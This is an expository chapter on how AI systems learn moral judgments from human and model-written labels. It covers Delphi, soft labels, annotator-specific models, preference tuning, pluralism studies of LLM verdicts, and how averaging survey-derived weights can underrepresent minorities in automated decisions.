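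Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes people's views. In their view, a verdict of "It's wrong" prescribes how people should act, whatever the system's builders intended. They think a society revises its ethics through disagreement and debate, and nobody can debate a model that gives no reasons and cannot be held accountable for its verdicts. They call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part.

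Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a descriptive model and as one half of a larger method, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed a procedure that starts from people's moral opinions and looks for patterns in them. In 1971, he added principles of justice that can overrule even widely held opinions. The combined method uses theory and common opinion to correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues intend Delphi as a first step on the common-opinion side.

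Jiang and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that an imperfect model of people's judgments could be better than a system with no moral training. AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and the researchers think regulation and human supervision cannot fully keep up with the systems' speed and scale. The journal version of their work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), opens with a similar concern, that millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions.

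The appeal to Rawls answers the charge that Delphi's builders simply equate the average opinion with the truth. But the first half of the method still needs the second. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang and colleagues write that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light and that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts of this kind. A fixed rule could overrule the model in such cases, but visitors to the website saw only the model's verdict. Delphi's creators added a disclaimer within days of the launch, and soon afterwards terms that visitors had to accept, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*.

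Defending Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments also makes the choice of annotators more important, because a description can be inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues say Rawls's procedure draws on the opinions of a wide variety of people. According to the available records, Delphi's annotators were mostly white, fairly young and college-educated, so Delphi at best describes a narrower group than the procedure calls for.

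### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of reducing several judgments to one label, researchers can train a model on the share of annotators who gave each answer. In the example of the private messages, this soft label would be 0.55 rather than "wrong". The standard training objective for a yes-or-no label penalizes a predicted probability q by:

loss = −0.55 × log(q) − 0.45 × log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q is 0.55, so the model learns that the case is nearly tied. The soft label does not correct the annotators' leaning, since the population's share is still 0.45. It also does not show whether the annotators form groups with firm, opposing views or are individually unsure.

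Falk and Lapesa tested soft labels on three datasets in which annotators had labelled the moral content of texts. Two of them, with 35,000 tweets and 16,000 Reddit posts, are labelled by moral foundation, and the third, with 9,000 arguments, by the human values expressed. These labels record which values a text appeals to, not whether an act is right or wrong, so the findings may not carry over fully to a model like Delphi. In all three datasets, annotators disagreed at least somewhat about most texts.

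The researchers first checked how much of the disagreement they could predict from features of the texts, such as length, emotional language and irony. These features explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement among the tweets, 10% among the Reddit posts and 3% among the arguments. The rest could come from the annotators' own values, carelessness or unmeasured features of the texts. None of the three datasets recorded the annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers could not separate these causes.

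The majority label represented some annotators much better than others. Falk and Lapesa used the F1 score to measure how well it matched each annotator's labels. The score is high only if a set of labels finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 for the tweets and from 0.63 to 0.99 for the arguments. A model could therefore match the majority perfectly and still predict some annotators' judgments poorly.

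They then trained the language model RoBERTa once on majority labels and once on soft labels:

| Dataset | Training labels | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement | F1 against the majority | F1 for the worst-matched fifth of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Majority | 0.16 | 0.639 | 0.519 |
| Arguments | Soft | 0.25 | 0.634 | 0.526 |
| Reddit posts | Majority | 0.29 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
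| Reddit posts | Soft | 0.41 | 0.712 | 0.620 |
| Tweets | Majority | 0.51 | 0.828 | 0.540 |
| Tweets | Soft | 0.54 | 0.821 | 0.547 |

Soft labels made the model's uncertainty reflect human disagreement better in every dataset, but made the model slightly worse at matching the majority. For the annotators it matched worst, they improved the match only slightly in two datasets and reduced it in the third. Although Falk and Lapesa see soft labels as fairer overall, these results support the narrower claim that soft labels make a model better at recognizing that people disagree, but not much better at predicting what people outside the majority would say.

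Soft labels also require more than one annotator per text. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 tweets with moral labels in four languages. Two annotators labelled the Portuguese tweets, but a single annotator labelled each of the English, Italian and Persian sets. The researchers discussed the guidelines with these annotators, which may have prevented misunderstandings. Even so, when a model disagrees with a Persian label, nobody can tell from the dataset whether the model is wrong or another Persian speaker would have agreed with it.

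### A separate adjustment for each annotator

A model can predict what the dissenters would say only if its input identifies the annotator. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) presents such a model for the same collection of tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators had labelled 35,108 tweets, most of which received three or four sets of labels. For each moral foundation, the model predicts whether a given annotator saw a virtue (such as care), a vice (such as harm) or neither.

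The researchers started with BERT, an older language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. In a standard classifier, a further step converts these numbers into one score for each of the three answers, and the scores into probabilities. Ren and colleagues added an "annotator layer", which changes the scores depending on who is answering. In its simpler version, each annotator has three numbers of their own, one per answer:

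scores for annotator j = shared scores for the text + bias of annotator j

As in the coin-flip models of McElfresh and colleagues, the probability of each answer is proportional to exp(score).

The 23 annotators' numbers form a table with 23 rows and three columns, which the researchers call the bias matrix. The model learns these 69 numbers together with everything else. Here is how they work for a single tweet with invented shared scores of 1.0 for care, 0 for harm and 1.5 for neither:

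| Annotator | Bias (care, harm, neither) | Care | Harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Often sees care | +0.8, −0.3, −0.5 | 64% | 8% | 29% |
| Rarely sees moral content | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | 16% | 10% | 74% |

This version can adjust how likely an annotator is to give a particular answer, but only by the same amount for every tweet. A more flexible version reduces each tweet to 256 features and gives each annotator a separate set of weights on them, 771 numbers per person. It can learn, for instance, that an annotator sees disloyalty in tweets about protests but not in tweets about sport.

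Ren and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary BERT classifier that gives the same prediction for everyone. They tested all three on new tweets and reported F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the three answers. Accuracy would have been misleading because, for purity, a model that always answered "neither" would be right about 91% of the time.

| Foundation | Score with the same prediction for everyone | Gain from the bias matrix | Gain from separate weights |
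|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Average of the five | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

Knowing who was answering helped most for authority and purity, two of the three foundations on which the annotators agreed least. It would not have helped if their disagreements had been pure noise, so the gains are good evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic, and that a majority vote discards information a model could use.

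It is less clear that the information concerns moral values. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned bias matrix with a count of how often each annotator used each label, relative to the overall average, and the model performed about as well. Much of the simpler version's gain may therefore come from knowing how freely each annotator applies moral labels. Two annotators leaned toward "neither" for both care and fairness, which could reflect caution about labelling rather than indifference to those values. Two others had similar biases for care but opposite ones for fairness, which general caution would not explain.

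Each annotator also labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average, and some pairs had few or no tweets in common. Apparent differences between two annotators could therefore partly reflect differences in the topics they labelled. The researchers had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds, which might have helped to tell these explanations apart.

### The people who never labelled anything

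Both versions of the annotator layer represent 23 specific people. The test used new tweets but the same annotators, so the scores do not show how well the model would predict a 24th person's answers. The matrix has no row for that person, and the model could estimate one only after they had labelled some tweets. Ren and colleagues suggest that annotators may fall into types that also describe other people, such as those who see virtues readily and those who look for vices. A newcomer might then need to label fewer tweets, but the model would still lack any type absent from the original 23.

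Annotators' demographic information may not help a model learn much about the values of demographic groups. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that used such information improved mainly by learning the habits of individual annotators, not patterns shared across a group. If that holds for moral labels, a model whose training data included one elderly annotator would learn a good deal about that annotator but rather little about elderly people.

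The bias matrix also cannot reveal a leaning that all the annotators share. During training, Ren and colleagues penalize the model if the average of the rows moves away from zero, so each row describes how a person differs from the other annotators. If all 23 were equally quick to see harm, their rows could all be zero, and the tendency would appear in the shared scores instead. A designer looking only at the matrix might conclude that the group had no bias.

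Keeping individual labels makes some corrections possible. In the private messages example, a researcher who knows each annotator's age group can recover the rates of 60% and 35% and reweight them to get the population's rate of 45%. A researcher who has only the majority label cannot do this. Reweighting also requires enough annotators from every relevant group who are typical of that group.

Many applications also need a single answer. To get one, Ren and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the majority labels. The bias matrix did about as well as ordinary BERT, but the version with separate weights did substantially worse, probably because it had to predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen. Better methods of combining the predictions might solve that problem, but they would still have to give each annotator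 some weight, and equal weights would reproduce any leaning the group had.

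## What large language models change

Delphi and the classifiers with an annotator layer learned from moral labels that researchers had collected for that purpose. A general-purpose large language model can give a moral verdict on almost any case without such labels. It learned first from an enormous amount of text written by many people, then from a much smaller group who compared its replies.

### From predicting text to giving verdicts

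In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training lowers this penalty, averaged over the whole collection:

loss = −log P(next word | all previous words)

Large language models are trained on text that includes advice columns, court reports, sermons and forum arguments. To predict how a sentence such as "Reading her messages was…" continues, a model has to learn which acts people condemn and in what circumstances.

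This greatly eases the shortage of examples. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network needed over 100,000 decisions to outperform a simple choice model on one narrow kind of dilemma. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) gave nine language models no training examples and asked them whether short claims about what somebody deserves were fair. The models' average accuracy ranged from 53% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The claims came from the ETHICS dataset, which has been public since 2020, so some models' pretraining data may have included the answers.

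The training text also doesn't represent people equally. Each word counts toward the loss, so people who publish more have more influence on the model, and people who publish nothing have none. Suppose a fifth of the population writes four fifths of the text about some act, and 70% of their text condemns it, compared with 40% of everyone else's. Then 64% of the text condemns the act, but if people write what they think, only 46% of the population does (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%). A survey researcher could correct this by reweighting responses by age, country or religion, but web text rarely comes with this information about its author.

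Pretraining has an advantage over a pooled set of labels because the model learns what text follows in a given context. It can continue a sermon differently from a post on an atheist forum, so it may contain many moral outlooks, though without any record of how many people hold each.

Developers then tune the model on preference data. Annotators choose between replies, and the developers fit a reward score r to their choices, usually with the logistic choice rule. They adjust the model to produce replies with higher rewards while staying close to the pretrained version. In the ideal case, the result is:

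probability after tuning ∝ probability before tuning × exp(r/k)

The coefficient k sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its pretrained version. Suppose the pretrained model is equally likely to call an act acceptable or unacceptable, and 62% of annotators prefer "acceptable", which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5. With a k of 1, the tuned model answers "acceptable" 62% of the time. With a k of 0.25 it does so 88% of the time, and with a k of 0.1, over 99%. Developers often choose small values, so the model can almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of annotators preferred.

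A dataset can have few annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH, a public English dataset from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people. That is an average of almost 1,500 per person, and the dataset does not link the choices to individuals.

### A wide range and a narrow default

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely models' ordinary replies match what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's sample to its population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and picked the best of four replies. Three were chosen by hand, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default reply from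 Meta's Llama 3.3.

The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones. The other contrasts survival, meaning economic and physical security, with self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both, but the English replies of 21 language models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people scored within the region the models covered.

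That percentage probably overstates the mismatch. Each person answered only about seven questions per dimension, if the questions were evenly divided, so someone picking at random could easily score 0.35 or 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise, which affects the models less because each model's score is an average over all the questions. The main analysis also excluded every case where a person chose the default Llama reply, which removed votes for the kind of answer models normally give. Neither point explains why all 21 models lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

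The models could express the other values when a prompt asked for diverse values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies independently, 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply, on average across models. When they asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. For survival values it rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt named none of these values, so the models must already have associated them with the requests.

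Pretraining partly eases the problem of representation, because a model can learn views from it that few annotators hold. But pretraining does not establish how common each view is. For example, a model may be able to write both a religious and a secular reply on request, but we cannot infer from this how many people would prefer each.

### Verdicts on dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), examines the proportions directly. It uses commenters' verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that three of Delphi's datasets draw on. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept every individual verdict, not just the majority verdict.

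Models tend to favor the narrator of a story, and their training data includes a lot of Reddit text. To limit both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post as a neutral third-person dilemma. They then asked the same model three times whether the result still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% for which it answered no every time. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. In a check with 100 people, readers of the retold versions gave the same answers about the main facts as readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time.

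On the original posts, the models matched commenters well when over 90% of them supported the narrator, and much worse when over 90% condemned the narrator. On the rewritten posts, the models did about equally well in both cases. People who ask a chatbot for advice tell the story from their own side, so the results below may be too favourable to the models.

For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked a model for as many verdicts as human commenters had given, with some randomness in its output. They then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts from the model and from people. If 55% of the commenters' verdicts and 90% of the model's were "acceptable", the difference is 35 percentage points. They also sorted the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups by how much the commenters agreed, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%.

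The study tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The best individual models were OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, with average differences of 23 to 25 points. Three Claude models had differences of 29 to 33 points, and models from the Llama, Mistral, DBRX and Qwen families had 31 to 34. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced the difference to 22 points. Simulating demographics did not eliminate the difference. It was 29 points when a model was told to answer as a Reddit user whose age and gender were drawn at random to match the commenters, and 27 points with profiles inferred from commenters' other activity on Reddit.

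Two simple strategies help to interpret these numbers. The first two rows of this table are calculations that assume consensus is spread evenly within each group:

| Source of the verdicts | Average difference, all dilemmas | Average difference, most contested dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 25 points | 5 points |
| The majority's verdict every time | 25 points | 45 points |
| Best single models | 23 to 25 points | About 34 points |
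| All models pooled | 22 points | About 30 points |
| Models steered with human value profiles | 8 points | 5 points |

On average, the best single models did about as well as a coin flip. They did better than a coin flip on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, and worse where opinion is closely divided. In an earlier version of the paper, posted in 2025, Russo, Röttger and colleagues report that the models usually defaulted to "acceptable" in contested cases. We would expect this pattern if tuning turns modest majorities into uniform answers, but the researchers did not test any model both before and after tuning.

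In the earlier version, 63% of people judged the behaviour acceptable and 27% judged it unacceptable. The later version reverses these figures. The earlier version is more plausible because the forum is usually lenient, but the figures add up to only 90% in both.

### Fewer values in the reasons

Russo and colleagues also used a language model to extract the values expressed in the reasons that commenters and models gave. They then reduced the 3,783 different phrases to 60 values with the help of GPT-4o mini and five human reviewers. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the values in models' reasons and 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values most underrepresented in the models' reasons.

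Within a single dilemma, people and models differed less. On a measure of value diversity that runs from 0 (one value only) to 1 (all 60 equally common), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Some of this gap may reflect writing style. Commenters phrase the same concern in many ways, and an automated classifier could be more likely to sort those phrasings under different values than it would a model's uniform prose.

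To widen the range, the researchers developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often people's comments mentioned each value, both overall and for topics such as family or money. They used these counts to draw random profiles, each a list of weighted values, and asked the model to judge the dilemma once with each profile. The profiles do not reveal which verdict people gave.

The method lowered the average difference from 22 points to 8. The share of the models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from the moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty and so on) did not help, perhaps because six broad categories are too coarse to guide a verdict. On 300 further dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the method lowered the difference from 24 points to 11.

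These results are strikingly good, given how much small groups differ by chance. Two separate groups of 32 people from the same community would differ by about 8 points on average over such dilemmas, and by about 10 on the most contested ones. The steered models differed from the human answers by 8 points on average and by 5 on the most contested dilemmas, where an exactly even split would also have produced 5. Varied profiles may therefore help partly by making the answers more balanced, whether or not they capture why people disagreed. But an even split on every dilemma could not have reached an average of 8, so the method must also have preserved agreement where people agreed.

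Because most users see one answer rather than 32, Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single reply that reflects more than one view. A hundred people each compared merged replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the merged replies as more pluralistic, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant, but with 500 independent comparisons, two equally good kinds of reply would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time.

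The human judges were people who chose to comment on one English-language forum. Russo and colleagues describe them as online, expressive and probably Anglo-American in their norms. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before adding their own, so their judgments may not be independent. The new dilemmas came from the same forum, so the steering method learned one community's values and predicted that community's verdicts. To use it for Brazil, a developer would first need reasons from a good sample of Brazilians.

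### When the pronoun changes the verdict

A language model's verdict can also depend on details that should not matter. Fernandes and colleagues took 550 claims, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", half labelled fair and half unfair. They rewrote each claim with different pronouns, names and markers such as "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person". Including the original, each claim had 27 versions, which made 14,850 sentences in total. Each model had to answer 1 for fair or 0 for unfair, with randomness switched off.

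The researchers looked most closely at Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, a 2025 model from xAI and the most accurate of the nine. Its judgments shifted most when the subject changed from "you", addressed to several women, to a single non-binary person in the third person. The share of claims it called fair rose by 43 percentage points, although the reason for deserving something stayed the same. Compared with all other variants together, claims about a non-binary person in the third person were 19.6 points more likely to be called fair, and claims addressed to several men were 22.9 points less likely.

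The changes had similar effects in most of the other models:

| Comparison | Difference in the share called fair | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Third person over second person | 36 points | LLaMA 3.2 (3B) |
| Non-binary people over men | 30 points | LLaMA 3.1 (8B) |
| Non-binary people over men | 10 points | GPT-4o mini |
| Women over men | 14 points | Gemma 2 (27B) |
| Women over men | 2 points | DeepSeek R1 Qwen (1.5B) |

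The labels in brackets give the number of adjustable parameters in billions. Fernandes and colleagues report identical differences between non-binary people and the other two groups for Grok and LLaMA 3.1, so one set is probably a copying error. The effects of person do not have this problem.

No humans judged the 27 variants, so some of the effects are hard to interpret. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can suggest that being a man is part of the reason, and a human reader might also find that less fair. That suggestion cannot explain why switching from "you" to "she" raised Grok's share by 17 points for the same claim about a woman.

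Fernandes and colleagues suggest that text about non-binary people often discusses equality, while text addressed to "you" often contains warnings and corrections. A model could associate these words with a verdict regardless of the claim. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, more text with the same associations would preserve the bias. The bias would also be hard to trace to any annotator, because it could arise even if no one had judged a non-binary person's claim more leniently. Models that read text do not always show this effect. When Fitzgerald changed names and genders in *Moral Stories*, the older model's accuracy stayed at 100%, although those stories had much clearer verdicts.

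### Models that label data for other models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly have language models write cases or label them. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues review 45 datasets and warn that testing models against data produced by other models is circular. A developer who wants to know how people judge a case learns only how an earlier model judged it.

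New datasets also contain material from old ones. Clausen and colleagues show links among 27 of the 45 datasets, and most of these go back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, three of the datasets behind Delphi. A model that does well on a dozen moral tests may therefore be matching the judgments of largely the same Reddit users and crowdworkers on each test.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured how far model-written labels can depart from human ones. One task was to decide whether each of 280 tweets was against abortion, in favour of it or neither. According to the human labels, 67.5% were against. Kotte tried a plain instruction and three alternatives, which stressed safety, described the model as a mere labelling function or asked it to reason first:

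| Model | Labelled "against", plain instruction | Range over all four instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% to 29.6% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% to 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.9% | 40.7% to 47.1% |
| Human labels | 67.5% | |

All three models moved tweets from "against" toward "neither", which Kotte calls neutrality bias. A second model trained on Zephyr's labels would learn that most of these tweets did not oppose abortion. More labels of this kind or a majority vote among the three models probably would not help much, because all three err in the same direction.

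Checking only the totals can hide such errors. In a second task, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, the same share as humans did. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out in the total (0.43 × 68.4% + 0.57 × 23.9% = 43.0%). Mistral labelled 75.2% of the same tweets as hate speech.

Kotte attributes these patterns to a tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Another explanation for the abortion results is that small models miss opinions that a tweet only implies, and so answer "neither". Asking Mistral to reason first brought its figure closer to the human one, which fits this explanation, but doing the same with Qwen made its figure worse. The evidence for neutrality bias comes from one topic and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable and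 may err differently. Kotte studied labels for social science, so the effect on a second model is an inference.

Even the research on human disagreement uses model-written labels. Russo and colleagues used models to retell the dilemmas and extract people's values. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the values in other models' replies, and its labels matched the team's own 80% to 91% of the time on the replies they had labelled. Both teams checked parts of this work against human judgments. Kotte recommends such checks and suggests that even 50 to 100 human labels can reveal whether a model's labels would change a study's conclusion.

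### Wider preference data

Other researchers have tried to recruit a broader group for the tuning stage. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They ran separate studies for 33 countries so that the countries most active on Prolific would not dominate the sample. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

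In late 2023, PRISM's participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person aimed for two conversations on any subject, two about their own values and two about something controversial in their community. They rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so PRISM records how strongly they preferred one reply to another, although two people may use the slider differently. Every rating is linked to an anonymous profile of the person's background and stated values, which lets researchers reweight the ratings or look for groups that disagree.

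Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English. The participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values. Their ratings averaged 54 out of 100 with a wide spread, whereas average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were 86 to 89.

Recruiting a diverse group of annotators does not help if all the candidate replies express similar values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of users who write to a chatbot about a loss, some wanting comfort from their faith and others wanting secular advice. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator's choice shows only which secular reply they dislike least.

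If each reply independently has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional reply 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising that chance to 60% would take about 23 replies, far too many for an annotator to compare. Asking for deliberately different replies, which Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling, reaches 60% with only four.

Researchers tested how the variety of replies offered to annotators affects training. Using prompts from the PRISM dataset, they had GPT-4o choose the reply that better fitted one target value, as a perfectly consistent annotator with traditional values might. They then tried to teach two Llama models that value by four methods, from adding examples to the prompt to reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on PRISM's original replies, the models' new answers fitted the target value better than their old ones about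 half the time, close to chance. After fine-tuning on deliberately varied replies, the new answers fitted it better about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training replies and scored the results, so its mistakes affected both conditions alike. The experiment is good evidence that the set of replies offered limits what a model can learn, but no human rated the results.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, in the five countries of their survey. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. In the opening round of each conversation, they chose between three deliberately different replies and one default reply. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the earlier collections:

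| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Countries with a balanced sample | None | 2 | 5 |

Having more answers from each person makes it easier to estimate individual preferences. At least ten people also judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in writing, which may help distinguish people who agree for different reasons.

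The balanced part of Community Alignment contains 2,215 people and matches the countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education, region, religion or politics. Everyone in it had signed up for labelling work. The conversations are mostly everyday requests, so they may contain few hard moral cases. Zhang and colleagues measured improvements in training with PRISM's prompts and a simulated annotator with a single value. A model tuned on Community Alignment would have to learn from thousands of people who want different things, and its developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

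## How errors in the data become errors in decisions

Once a model has estimated people's moral weights, a system can use them to choose the option with the higher estimated utility. The size of the difference doesn't affect the choice, so a car will swerve whether the estimated utility of swerving is higher by 0.01 or by 3. Many errors in the weights therefore leave the decision unchanged, but a small error can reverse it when the options have nearly equal estimated utilities.

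### When an error reverses a decision

Suppose option A is truly better than option B, and call the difference in their utilities the gap. The system wrongly chooses B only if the error in the estimated gap favours B and is larger than the gap itself. That error comes from the weights:

error in the gap = sum over features of (error in the weight) × (difference between the options on that feature)

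An error in the weight a model gives to age cannot affect a choice between two patients of the same age, and its effect grows with the difference in their ages.

If the true gap is 0.2 and estimates from different random samples scatter around it with a standard error of 0.2, about 16% of the estimates will fall more than one standard error below the truth and have the wrong sign. About 16 of every hundred models refitted on new samples would then choose B. If there were no random error but the survey design shifted every estimate by −0.3, the estimated gap would always be −0.1, and every refitted model would choose B in every case of this type.

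Real estimates contain both kinds of error. Each row of this table assumes four times as many answers as the row above, which halves the standard error:

| Standard error | Models choosing B, no systematic error | Models choosing B, systematic error of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 84% |
| 0.05 | Under 0.1% | 98% |

More data makes the wrong decision very unlikely in the middle column and almost certain in the last.

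A hospital would normally use one model, which would repeat its random error until somebody refitted it. But another hospital's model, or next year's, would probably go wrong in different cases and sometimes favour the patients whom the first one harmed. A systematic error recurs in every survey of the same design and harms the same people. Suppose the data understate the case for the older of two patients by 0.3, and the true differences in strength between the two patients' cases follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system would then wrongly choose the younger patient in about 12% of pairs and never wrongly choose the older one.

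A wrong decision loses utility equal to the true gap between the options, so mistakes in close cases lose little on average. That is why the weights in Flanigan and Si's simulation could be noticeably wrong while the decisions lost only about 1% of the available utility. But a small average loss can still fall entirely on one group, as it does on older people in the example of the two patients.

### One model for 1.3 million voters

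In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues describe a complete method for turning survey answers into decisions. They collect pairwise choices, fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices, average these weights into one summary model, and apply a voting rule to the options in each new dilemma. They average the weights in advance because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run 1.3 million separate models.

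Their choice rule closely resembles the logistic one, but with normally distributed noise. For this kind of model, they prove that the voting rule in the last step hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support, will accept whichever option has the highest utility under the averaged weights. Plurality voting, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

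Averaging the weights settles the difficult choice that the theorem seems to remove. The rules agree because they operate on the summary model, which represents the population as many copies of one slightly inconsistent person. The same rules could disagree if applied to the real people's preferences. In the earlier example, where a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B, a majority vote among the real people would choose A, while any of these rules would choose B after the weights were averaged.

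The composition of the sample affects the average directly, because every visitor counts once. Suppose one group's weights favour A by 0.6 and everyone else's favour B by 0.4. If the first group makes up a share s of the sample, the average gap is:

0.6 × s − 0.4 × (1 − s) = s − 0.4

When the first group is half of the sample, A wins by 0.1. If that group is only 30% of the population, B should have won by 0.1, so the model could have made the wrong decision even if it estimated everyone's weights perfectly.

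Averaging also gives more influence to people with larger fitted weights, which is why Ann's and Ben's influence depended on how consistently they answered. The model has 23 features, but the average visitor made only about 14 comparisons, so some set of weights can usually reproduce all of a person's answers. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution. The size of the fitted weights depends on technical details such as when the computer stops searching, so those details would partly determine how much each person's opinion counts.

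Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers per person may be too few to model each individual accurately, but they expect much of the noise to cancel when the models are averaged. Averaging would not remove a leaning that most visitors share. In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five options, models fitted to 30 answers per person picked the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 answers.

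With the real data, the researchers could test only the averaging step, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma. They compared the summary model's choice with a Borda count over the individual models, estimated by sampling. The two methods agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that averaging rarely changed the winner in this dataset. But both methods used the same fitted weights from the same self-selected visitors, so the test could not detect errors that came from the weights or the sample.

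The researchers call the Moral Machine system a proof of concept. Some of them also helped apply the approach to food donations with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of those voters predicted roughly 90% of their choices. These voters know the problem and have a stake in it, which addresses two weaknesses of the Moral Machine data. Someone still has to decide how many recipients to include for each donor or employee, and that ratio changes the average just as s does above.

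### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how often a minority gets its way when a system averages weights. They assumed two groups, each with identical members, gave every person's set of weights the same overall size, and let the options vary equally in all directions. Let θ be the angle between the two groups' weights. The groups then disagree in θ/180° of cases. A minority with a share α of the population wins a fraction φ/θ of those disputes, where:

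tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The formula gives these results:

| Cases in which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. If the system is meant to give each group its share, averaging fails even with perfect data. The shortfall is not a fault if the system is meant to maximize average utility and the two groups' utilities are comparable, because averaging does that.

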